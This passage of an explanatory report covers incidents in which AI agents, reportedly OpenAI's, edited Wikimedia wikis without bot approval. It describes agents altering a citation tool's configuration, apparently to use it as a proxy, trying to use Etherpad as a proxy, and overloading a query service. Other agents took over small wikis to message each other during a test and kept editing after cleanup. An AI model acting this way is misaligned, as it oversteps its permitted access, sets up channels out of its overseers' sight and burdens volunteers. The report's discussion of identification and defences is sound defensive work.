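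The agents edited Wikimedia wikis without seeking bot approval. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice pages, and none were on pages that general readers normally see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation believed these edits were potentially malicious and intended to let the agents use the tool as a proxy, a service that would fetch data from other sites for them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes this part of the Foundation's statement at length.

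Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool the Foundation hosts, as a proxy. Some left notes there about their tasks, but the notes did not seem to lead to coordination. Others made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a search service for Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation thought this traffic might have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

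The agents in the Foundation's statement apparently caused problems while pursuing their own tasks. The Foundation did not report that anyone had planted instructions for them or that they had leaked private data in talk-page replies, so the statement does not describe prompt injection. Removing talk-page access would not have addressed the problems with the citation tool or the traffic. Tighter permissions on the tool's configuration and limits on automated requests would have been more relevant.

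The Foundation had to investigate before attributing the activity to OpenAI's agents, and even then it wrote only that it "believed" OpenAI ran them. It asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them.

A label that an agent writes for itself would only partly meet this demand, because any program can copy the label or leave it out. A company could cryptographically sign its agents' requests, and a wiki could check the signature before accepting an edit. The wiki could then easily detect a false claim to be an OpenAI agent. But the check would not expose an agent that sent unsigned requests through a home internet connection, or show whether an attacker had hijacked an agent whose requests were signed.

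### The cost to volunteers and small wikis

Almost all of these controls need people to run them. By March 2026, Wikipedia's administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI-written text, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The Foundation also pays for the extra traffic. In 2025 it reported that bots had driven a 50% rise in bandwidth use since 2024. According to Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026), Deckelmann argued that AI companies were leaving others, including smaller organisations, to carry the burden.

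Small wikis have had worse trouble, with far fewer people to handle it. According to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents took over parts of a German wiki in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Willison (2026) recounted in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on a web research test and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on the wiki to help each other with it. Moderators cleaned up in early June, but the agents made thousands more edits later that month.

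If checking and reverting an edit takes 30 seconds, 10,000 edits would take one volunteer about 83 hours. Tools that revert an account's edits in bulk can shorten this, but a moderator first has to work out which accounts belong to agents.

Even a few edits can be a burden on a site with one maintainer. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. A teacher running such a site is unlikely to have edit filters, patrollers or an approvals committee. The simplest protection is to let only approved accounts edit. This would stop most unwanted agents, but it would also prevent students and other visitors from correcting mistakes without first asking for approval.
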